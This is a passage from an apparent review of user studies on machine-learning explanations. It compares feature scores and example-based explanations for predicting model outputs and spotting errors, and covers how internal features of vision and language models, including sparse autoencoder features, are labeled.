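Feature scores can also fail because people use them to infer something the scores don't measure. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked 80 online participants, in four groups of 20, whether a model's output would rise if one feature of a case increased. Each person practiced on 15 cases with feedback, then answered 15 more without it.

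| Explanation | Correct answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | ± 12.4 |
| None | 48.6% | ± 5.6 |
| GAM (a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature) | 45.7% | ± 7.2 |
| SHAP | 41.4% | ± 6.1 |

LIME's weights estimate how the output changes as a feature goes up or down near the current case, which is what people needed to know. SHAP's scores compare the current value with a baseline. Suppose a model's output is highest for people aged 40 and falls evenly on both sides. Compared with a baseline of 25, a 45-year-old gets a positive SHAP score for age, but getting older would lower the output. People who take the positive score to mean that the output rises with age will answer incorrectly. That may be why the SHAP group did slightly worse than a coin toss, although the difference from the group without explanations was not significant.

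The ranking reversed when Chen, Johnson and colleagues asked another 80 people whether a model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages. Participants saw plots of many explanations at once. They were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 64.4% with GAM and 48.0% with LIME. So results for one kind of feature attribution don't carry over to other kinds or other tasks.

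### Photographs and their neighbors

Nearest examples did improve predictions in *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), which tested a classifier that decided whether photographs were about baseball. For each of 60 photographs, 149 online participants judged whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw that answer. In the first block of 20, everyone saw only the photograph. In the other two blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbors. The classifier represents a photograph as 4,096 numbers, which the researchers reduced to a position on a flat map to find these neighbors. The table shows the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

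| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone in every block | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbors shown in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The gap of 1.5 photographs (7.5 percentage points) in the last block was highly significant. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so anyone who recognized baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. Even with neighbors, people barely beat that score, and without neighbors they fell below it.

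People without neighbors correctly recognized about 98% of the photographs, so they would have scored nearly 14 points if they had just assumed that the classifier saw what they saw. Instead, they seem to have expected errors but guessed wrongly where they would occur. The neighbors may have helped people find the real errors or stopped them from expecting errors where there were none. Glasgow and colleagues did not report separate results for the classifier's right and wrong answers, which would have distinguished the two.

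Participants did better when more of the neighbors matched the classifier's answer, so they may have treated the neighbors as votes. This strategy is sensible, but it works only while the neighbors are on the screen. The experiment had no final block without neighbors, so it did not test whether people had learned anything general about the classifier.

The neighbors also changed how participants classified the photographs themselves. Participants classified 98.9% correctly in the first block, but about 93% in the other two. Some apparently looked at a photograph of another sport surrounded by baseball scenes and decided that it showed baseball too. In such cases, they may have predicted the classifier's error only because they had made the same error.

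### Agents that drive

Prototypes can also explain agents, which are programs that take actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny et al., 2023) introduces PW-Net, which adds a layer of prototypes to an already trained agent. Each action, such as braking or turning left, has its own prototypes, which are typical situations for that action. The agent chooses an action by how closely the current situation resembles these prototypes. In a user study, people were better at judging when to trust the agent and performed better on their task with PW-Net than with standard explanations or none.

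The original prototypes for the racing game were chosen by hand. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automated that step and tested the result on two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenes, but new types of road and red obstacles made it fail in the other ten.

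The groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. In the unfamiliar ones, people with prototypes were more likely to expect the car to fail, while the other group tended to overestimate its safety. Vamshi and Yang report no significance tests for this difference. Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so someone who expected failure just because a scene looked nothing like the prototypes would have been right every time. Unfamiliarity is a warning sign, but the experiment should have included unfamiliar scenes that the car handled well, to test whether people could tell them from the failures. The sentence about millions of simulations may also have made the group without prototypes too confident.

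Kenny's later research replaced prototypes with named concepts, which are closer to feature-based explanations. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) describes CW-Net, which makes a self-driving car's planner use concepts such as "close to cyclist" in its decisions and displays them. In tests, it helped a safety driver in a real car on a private track, and non-experts in larger online simulations, predict what the car would do.

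One incident on the track shows how a named concept can correct belief projection. The car kept stopping near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist, as a person would have. The displayed concepts showed that it had not. The car had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and only its emergency brake had stopped it. A driver who knows this will slow down earlier next time. Showing the driver similar past scenes might not have helped, because a car that stops near cyclists looks the same whether or not it has detected them.

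### Language models

People can't be expected to predict a language model's answer word for word, so researchers often ask them whether the answer will be correct. In the terms used earlier, this measures how well people approximate z, which marks the model's errors, rather than g, its output. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and asked again about the first. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. The answer people saw was in effect a single example of the model's behavior, without any explanation.

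For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other. When it did, the changes followed a pattern. For example, a wrong answer to a chemistry question made people doubt the model's knowledge of metabolism, while a correct answer about a television comedy didn't affect their expectations for arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than correct ones. A small language model trained on the survey predicted from the questions which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the observed answer was correct.

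This fits Shepard's law, but questions that people find similar may not be similar for a language model. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. It also solved an economics problem but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

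Such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People quickly learn to use the first only for arithmetic, which it always gets right. If they conclude that the second is good at all mathematics and use it equally for all three subjects, it will be wrong a third of the time.

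To measure how well people's expectations fit a model, Vafa and colleagues gave each prediction a score of

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where b is the person's estimate that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then scaled the average so that the best possible result is 1. A higher α puts more weight on questions the model gets wrong. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use the model when it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest.

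Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But at α = 99, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, based on only 500 pairs of questions per model. Someone who ignored the observed answers and gave every question a 62% chance would also have scored about 0.38 or 0.39. This suggests that people learn little from one answer about where any model will fail. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was especially misleading. People's estimates in this part of the study also came from the small language model trained on the survey, not directly from people.

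Seeing more answers may not be enough to fix this. In the experiment with GPT-4o described earlier, people with more experience of generative AI predicted the model's choices no better than others. Newer studies, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, test whether reading a model's own explanation of an answer helps people predict the model's behavior. Such explanations need not consist of examples or feature scores, so even a clear benefit would not show which of those is more useful.

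### Where the psychological predictions stand

The psychological theories suggest that feature scores should help most when people can add them up and reuse them. The results for LIME fit this, since it clearly helped when the features were fields, which recur across examples, but not when they were words, which mostly don't. The number of features on the screen can't explain the difference, because LIME showed five in both tasks. But both of Hase and Bansal's networks could combine features in complicated ways, and none of these experiments compared an additive model with a non-additive one or varied only the number of features.

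In the Bayesian Teaching experiment, examples mainly helped with unfamiliar categories, but in Glasgow and colleagues' experiment they helped with baseball, which most participants could recognize almost perfectly. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Glasgow and colleagues used neighbors, which are photographs that the classifier represented similarly, whatever their true category. These give people information about the model that they would lack even if they knew baseball well.

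How much the examples within a class vary may matter too. The baseball photographs included stadiums, trading cards and children playing, so no single picture could represent them all. Exemplar theory predicts that nearest neighbors should help more than one prototype for a class like this, but none of these experiments compared the two. The racing-agent experiment used one prototype for each action, and no group saw several examples of each action instead.

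The prediction that individual examples help people learn a model's exceptions also remains untested. A test would need a model with known exceptions and a group that sees some of them with the model's output before predicting others without help. Van der Waa and colleagues' system had no exceptions to learn, since a few thresholds accounted for all of its advice.

### Simulated users

Researchers can usually test only a few kinds of explanation on people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues propose screening them first with SimEvals, which replace the participant with a machine-learning model. The model is given the same information a person would see, such as a case and its LIME weights, and learns from practice cases to answer the experiment's question. If it can't learn to do so with a certain kind of explanation, that explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

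The table compares simulated users that had practiced on 16 cases with real people.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a personal record | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict whether the output rises when a feature increases | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
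| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

LIME came first in both tasks, for both simulated users and people. The two groups did different things in the first task, so their agreement there is less impressive than it looks. The figures for people are Hase and Bansal's results on tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual simulation. In the forward test, students saw no explanations of the cases they had to predict. The simulated users did see explanations, and a LIME explanation can reveal the answer; with LIME and 100 practice cases, they reached 100%.

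The second task is stronger evidence because people and simulated users answered the same kind of question with the same information. Even there, the simulated users were 25 points more accurate than people with LIME. Many participants learned to use the weights, but others did not. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against using a simulated user's accuracy to forecast human accuracy, and against relying on small differences between explanations.

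Simulated users of this kind also lack most of the traits that make people hard to help. They don't forget the practice cases, have opinions about who ought to earn more than \$50,000, or start out assuming that the model makes decisions the way they do. CoAX adds forgetting and human strategies, but its study didn't include example-based explanations.

SimEvals has the same gap. Chen, Johnson and colleagues left out Hase and Bansal's prototype method because it had not outperformed the standard ones, so they never checked whether simulated users respond to examples as people do. They may not, because a person who sees a photograph of a stadium next to one of a baseball card brings years of knowledge about what the two have in common, which a program trained on 16 cases lacks. Simulated users should reproduce the results of a human experiment that includes both examples and feature scores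 before anyone uses them to choose between the two. Hase and Bansal's experiment had too few participants to serve as the standard.

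## Which kind of explanation helps people notice the model's mistakes?

People who get advice from a model need to know when to ignore it. Explanations in general have not helped much with this. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI advice, about half of which included explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. Studies comparing examples with feature scores have produced conflicting results about which is better, and even about whether examples protect people from wrong advice or make them more likely to follow it.

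### Thinking aloud about the model's advice

The best-known result in favor of examples comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Most of its 26 participants were experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year, and the other half judged which of five professions a short biography described. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's advice while thinking aloud. Eight cases came with LIME scores. The other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was wrong on three cases in each set of eight.

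The table combines both tasks and is calculated from the study's detailed counts.

| | Correct alone | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, feature scores | 73% | 88% |
| Model right, examples | 68% | 88% |
| Model wrong, feature scores | 40% | 21% |
| Model wrong, examples | 49% | 44% |

When the model was wrong, people with feature scores gave up many of their correct answers, while people with examples kept most of theirs. Participants happened to do better alone on the cases that later came with examples, which explains part of the gap between 21% and 44%. Overall, people with examples were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with about 60% alone and 62.5% for the model. But nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the study can't show that examples are better than advice alone.

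Participants overrode the model in three ways:

- They already had a firm opinion. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn good money and ignored the model's prediction about one.
- They found evidence against the prediction in the explanation. One participant correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the two examples, which were both about professors.
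- They noticed signs that the model was unreliable on this kind of case. With examples, most people did this when the model had misjudged the neighbors. With feature scores, the main sign was that the scores for and against nearly canceled out, and few people noticed it.

Feature scores also interfered with people's own judgment. One participant described scanning the colored words instead of reading the biography. Participants who saw feature scores replaced the correct profession with the model's wrong one ten times. In four of these cases, they followed the advice even though they disagreed with the explanation.

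Eleven participants preferred feature scores, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores did better with examples. This is weak evidence that preferences are misleading, since each person made only eight decisions with each format and one lucky guess could raise a score by 12.5 percentage points. Still, there was a similar mismatch in the earlier experiment on the fat content of food.

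### Physicians and heartbeats

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern among 11 physicians and three medical students. A model classified single heartbeats as normal or as one of three types of abnormal beat. One interface highlighted the parts of the signal with the highest LIME scores and gave the model's probability. Another showed the 50 most similar training heartbeats, labeled by type. A third also let people stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and see how its neighbors changed.

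| Interface | Agreement with right predictions | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights and probability | 64% | 73% |
| Labeled neighbors | 70% | 48% |
| Labeled neighbors and editor | 67% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of the 14 talked themselves out of a correct first impression. One was about to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found reasons why it looked normal. With neighbors, participants often held off deciding and wanted more information about the patient, which is a reasonable response to a doubtful prediction. Each interface included only four wrong predictions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

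The neighbors also gave people more information than the highlights did. In this interface, the prediction was the most common label among the 50 neighbors. A physician could see how many neighbors had a different label, and whether those neighbors looked more like the patient's heartbeat than the majority did.

### Experiments that found no benefit

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, randomly assigned 274 people to four groups. Participants named the bird species in each photograph using a reference picture of each species, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs. Example-based explanations showed the two training photographs that the model represented most similarly to the one being identified, without labels. Feature-based explanations were SHAP highlights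 on the photograph.

| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Feature scores | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than the AI's advice alone. The evidence that examples increased reliance on wrong advice comes from combining the two groups that saw them. When the AI's advice was wrong, people in these groups were between 1 and 25 percentage points less likely to keep a right answer than people who saw no explanations (95% confidence interval). They did not differ significantly from people who saw only feature scores.

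In a second part, participants predicted the AI's suggestion for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both neighbors belonged to the species it suggested, people with examples predicted its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people with feature scores. This result depends on a single photograph, but it fits the distinction between predicting the model's output, g, and predicting its errors, z. Two pictures of the suggested species show people what the AI will answer and also make that answer look reasonable.

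Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI advice, some had advice alone, and four groups had advice with an explanation. The example-based explanation showed the three most similar past applications with the AI's prediction for each, but not the true outcome. Neither these examples nor SHAP scores significantly improved people's accuracy. The AI was wrong on three of the eight loans, and people agreed with it 72%, 73% and 85% of the time on those three.

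Counterfactual examples came closest to helping, but their effect missed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.015, threshold 0.01). Participants also found them harder to understand than feature scores. Cau and Spano measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and found that it made no difference to accuracy or to how difficult people found the task. A lack of interest in thinking hard therefore doesn't seem to explain why the explanations failed.

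Wang and Yin's research supports feature scores. According to Cau and Spano, its participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Signed feature scores did best on a combination of understanding the model, recognizing its uncertainty and relying on it appropriately, at least for people who knew something about the subject. Casolin and colleagues add that feature scores, but not examples, helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones.

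### Whether the examples reveal past mistakes

The studies differ most clearly in what people could learn from the examples about the model's errors.

| Study | What the examples showed | Procedure | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | True answer and model's prediction | Thinking aloud | Followed it less with examples than with feature scores |
| Suresh and colleagues | True answer | Thinking aloud | Followed it less with examples than with feature scores |
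| Casolin and colleagues | No labels | Survey | Followed it more with examples than without explanations |
| Cau and Spano | Model's prediction | Survey | No clear benefit from examples |

Wang and Yin's examples fit the pattern too. According to Chen and colleagues, these examples included only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so people never saw it fail on a similar case.

The table would also make sense if examples helped only people who were thinking aloud in front of a researcher and therefore paid closer attention. We can use the counts from Chen and colleagues to distinguish between the two explanations, because everyone in that study was thinking aloud but only some examples revealed mistakes. The next table covers the 78 decisions in which the model was wrong and people saw examples.

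| Model's predictions on the two neighbors | Correct alone | Correct with advice and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (23 decisions) | 65% | 87% |
| At least one right (55 decisions) | 42% | 25% |

When the model had misjudged both neighbors (the similar cases shown as examples), people nearly always rejected its advice. Otherwise, examples protected people from the model's mistakes no better than feature scores did, since accuracy with feature scores fell from 40% to 21%. So the benefit of examples came almost entirely from seeing the model fail on two similar cases. The numbers are small, but thinking aloud alone seems unlikely to have produced this difference.

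The warning was also unusually reliable, since the model had never misjudged both neighbors in the 130 decisions with examples where its advice was right. A larger set of cases would probably include some false alarms. But the warning was missing for most of the model's mistakes, and people with two reassuring neighbors had little reason to look further.

Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect true answers to matter. They prove that an explanation calculated from a case and the model's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker, who already knows how likely each outcome is given the facts of the case. Real people don't know these probabilities, but they can learn a little about them from a similar case shown with its true outcome. Guo and colleagues also estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from seeing only an explanation of a chest X-ray model. Nearest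 examples offered a larger gain than LIME or SHAP scores, but a much smaller one than the patient's own data.

### Similar examples or typical ones

Examples shown without their true answers may still expose a mistake if they do not seem to match the case. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. One group saw the three most similar training images from the class the model predicted, while the other saw three images typical of that class.

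To find the typical images, Ford and Keane first took the median of each pixel across the class, which gives a prototype. They used LIME to find the regions that mattered for individual images and another method, SAGE, to keep only those that mattered across the class. Each candidate image N then gets a score for its distance from the prototype P:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\lVert M^i\odot(N-P)\rVert^2$$

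Each mask M^i keeps the pixels in one important region and sets the rest to zero. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation. The digit that the model is classifying doesn't appear in the formula, so this method favors typical images over images similar to that digit. In a sample of 100 digits, the chosen images were closer to the prototype than ordinary neighbors were (an average distance of 4.14 against 5.55) but farther from the digit being classified (6.87 against 4.92).

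In the experiment, 98 people rated from 1 to 5 how correct each classification was. Half of the 36 classifications were wrong.

| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.68 seconds | 12.93 seconds |

People shown typical examples were better at recognizing mistakes and also faster, with almost no loss of confidence in correct classifications. Their trust in the system did not change. A misread digit probably resembles the odder members of the wrong class, so the nearest examples make the mistake look plausible, while typical ones make the mismatch easier to see.

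This may also be why examples did not clearly help people predict errors in the Bayesian Teaching experiment, where the program often had to find examples that resembled the misclassified photograph. Ford and Keane's result supports Karolczak and Stefanowski's idea that a clash with a prototype can alert people to an error, at least for simple images. But Ford and Keane did not test feature scores or include a group without explanations, so their result only ranks two kinds of examples.

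One earlier study, by Kim and colleagues, compared prototypes with feature scores and, according to Chen and colleagues, found less overreliance with prototypes. However, Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how closely the prototypes resembled the case, and that question alone may have led people to notice the mismatch.

However, the choice between similar and typical examples can't explain the main conflict, because all four studies in the earlier table used nearest neighbors and got different results.

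Typical examples can also make a failing system look better. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a program guesses what it is. Some users saw normative examples, which were other people's drawings of the same thing, and others saw comparative examples, which were similar-looking drawings of other things. When the program failed to recognize a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve opinions of the program, possibly because they exposed its limits. These users already knew that the program had failed, so the study measured how they made sense of a mistake, not whether they could detect one.

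### Expertise and the kind of task

Expertise affects how people use explanations, but not in the same way in every study. Physicians benefited from labeled neighbors. In the bird experiment, examples mainly changed the reliance of participants who were already good at the task. Casolin and colleagues also describe a study by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than others when accurate-looking examples accompanied wrong advice.

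Chen and colleagues argue that examples should be especially useful to people who know little about a subject, because they can see the model fail on similar cases without needing to know the subject themselves. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people chosen for their low scores usually do better the next time anyway, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Familiarity with machine learning may matter more, because someone who has trained models is likely to know that errors cluster among similar cases.

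The type of data explains even less of the disagreement between studies. Chen and colleagues found a benefit with both tables and text, while Cau and Spano found none with tables. In an earlier stock-trading study that Cau and Spano summarize, people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when shown examples than when shown feature scores or rules. Studies with images disagree too. Examples made people more likely to follow wrong advice in the bird experiment, but they helped people identify it in a study by Humer and colleagues, summarized by Casolin and colleagues. Feature scores had no significant effect in the Humer study.

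A better test would randomly assign people to see the same neighbors with no labels, with the model's predictions, or with both the predictions and the true answers. It would also include one group that sees feature scores and another that sees only the model's advice. None of these studies included all of those conditions.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Besides the mistakes on single cases discussed so far, a model can be right on nearly every test case for a bad reason, such as relying on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Such a spurious cue has no real connection to the answer, so the model will fail when the cue is missing or appears in the wrong place.

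Saliency maps can highlight a spurious cue without making people reject the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which every dog appeared in front of a bamboo forest and every bird in front of the sky. The maps reflected these backgrounds, but participants varied widely in how they rated the model and did not reject it as clearly as they rejected models with other faults.

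In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could discover a spurious cue by themselves. They trained models to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In their user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts. A control group saw only predictions. Half the participants knew there might be a spurious cue.

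None of the explanations helped people who had no warning. One reason is that a map can highlight a tag only in a picture that contains one, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at such a picture. Even with a warning, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. Maps also made models appear to rely on cues they did not use.

Researchers have not tested prototypes on people in the same way. The bird network described earlier suggests that prototypes would have similar trouble with cues that are hard to see. It learned to use traces of JPEG compression, but its explanations showed only matching bird parts. People may do better with visible patterns. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), crowd workers could describe patterns that image classifiers had learned, most often ones related to an object's color or shape.

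Users can check a suspected cue more directly by editing the input. In a version of Suresh and colleagues' interface for sketches, erasing the inner rings of an onion changed its nearest neighbors almost entirely to blueberries, which suggests that the model recognized onions by their rings. But the user has to think of erasing the rings. In the heartbeat study, 10 of the 14 participants used the editor to test specific ideas about the model, but the medical students often said they didn't know enough to think of anything to test.

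## Do examples help people understand a model's internal features?

The user who erased the onion's rings was guessing at what the model had detected in the drawing. Researchers can look for this more directly by studying internal features, which are units or directions in a model's activations that respond to a recognizable property, such as rings or dog faces. These are different from the input features that LIME and SHAP score. The numbers inside a network don't show what an internal feature stands for, so researchers usually explain it with the inputs that activate it most. A name like "dog face" normally comes from looking at such examples.

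### Which picture activates the unit?

The simplest internal feature is a single unit. In many image networks, this is one channel of a layer, which detects the same pattern everywhere in the picture. Real photographs that strongly activate a unit can be ambiguous. If they all show birds, the unit might respond to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Synthetic pictures were supposed to solve this problem by containing only what the unit responds to. To make one, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, with constraints that make the result look less like noise.

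Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such pictures help people. Participants usually saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all real or all synthetic. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. This task is forward simulation of a single unit rather than of the model's output.

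In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to counterfactual simulation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Both experiments used GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

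| Test | Real photographs | Synthetic pictures | No pictures to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph (10 people) | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Same test, second experiment (23 people) | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Same test, with only one strongly activating picture to learn from | 73% | 64% | Not tested |
| Choose the better covered copy (50 people per condition) | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

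In the first test, real photographs were clearly better, and people answered faster and more confidently with them. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Adding weakly activating pictures tended to improve accuracy. This fits the idea behind criticisms, that people also need to see what a category excludes.

In the covering test, every kind of picture helped only a little. Someone who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63% without learning anything about the unit. One group did no better than the others despite seeing photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, which in effect combine an example with a saliency map. The two lead researchers also took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points. These weak results are partly due to the test, since a square is a crude way to remove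 one property from a photograph. But they suggest people can recognize the kind of picture that activates a unit without knowing which part of it matters.

### Newer networks and less extreme pictures

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first test with nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and some networks had learned from 400 million images instead of one million. For each network, 63 online participants judged a total of 84 randomly chosen units. With real photographs, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder to understand, although most differences between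 networks were not significant.

The 80% accuracy also depends on an easy test, because people judged the photographs with the most extreme activations in the collection. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced these with photographs from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit strongly compared with most others. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples people were shown were real photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

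So the strongest examples are closer to caricatures than to prototypes. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 are above the 99th percentile of a unit's activation, and an explanation with nine pictures uses only the very top of that group. Posner and Keele found that varied examples help people classify unusual cases, which suggests showing pictures from the whole range of activation. The 2023 experiment didn't test this, because it used test pictures that activated the unit less strongly but kept the extreme ones as the explanation.

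### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Examples can be even more misleading for language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. One neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were all questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

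Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 82% of those for random directions (arbitrary weighted sums of neurons), but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction, which are its top examples, tend to resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the top examples differ between collections.

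Many neurons really do respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate these. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the list of activations in one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), and f is the longer list of SAE features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step approximately rebuilds x from f, and training rewards an accurate copy and a small number of active features. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model turns 3,584 activations into 16,384 features. In the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), fewer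 than 60 features were active at a time.

SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, but researchers have to interpret them from examples, so the choice of text still matters. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens for examples, but in one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never activated, so they had no examples of those features.

### How features get verbal labels

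People can't read examples for hundreds of thousands of features, so language models do most of the labeling. One model is given texts that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label. A second model is given only the label and some new text, and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is forward simulation again, with a language model making the predictions instead of a person.

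Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. But in 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that labels by two newer models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about as well as human ones.

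A label can be too narrow and still produce a high correlation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 9 on "return", 3 on "retreat" and 0 on four other words. If the label is "the word 'return'", the second model may predict 9 for "return" and 0 for the other five words, missing the activation on "retreat". The correlation is still 0.94, because the strongest activation dominates it.

Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper yes-or-no tests. In detection, the second model decides whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels fit particular texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for the original method and 0.59 for detection.

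These tests include texts that don't activate the feature, but random texts rarely come close to activating it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to code in the Dart programming language, although the feature's published label was about web development in general. Suppose a detection test uses 100 texts with Dart code and 100 random texts, two of which are about web development in other languages. The broad label is right for 198 of the 200 texts, or 99%. If the 100 random texts were replaced with texts about web development in other languages, the label would be right only 50% of the time.

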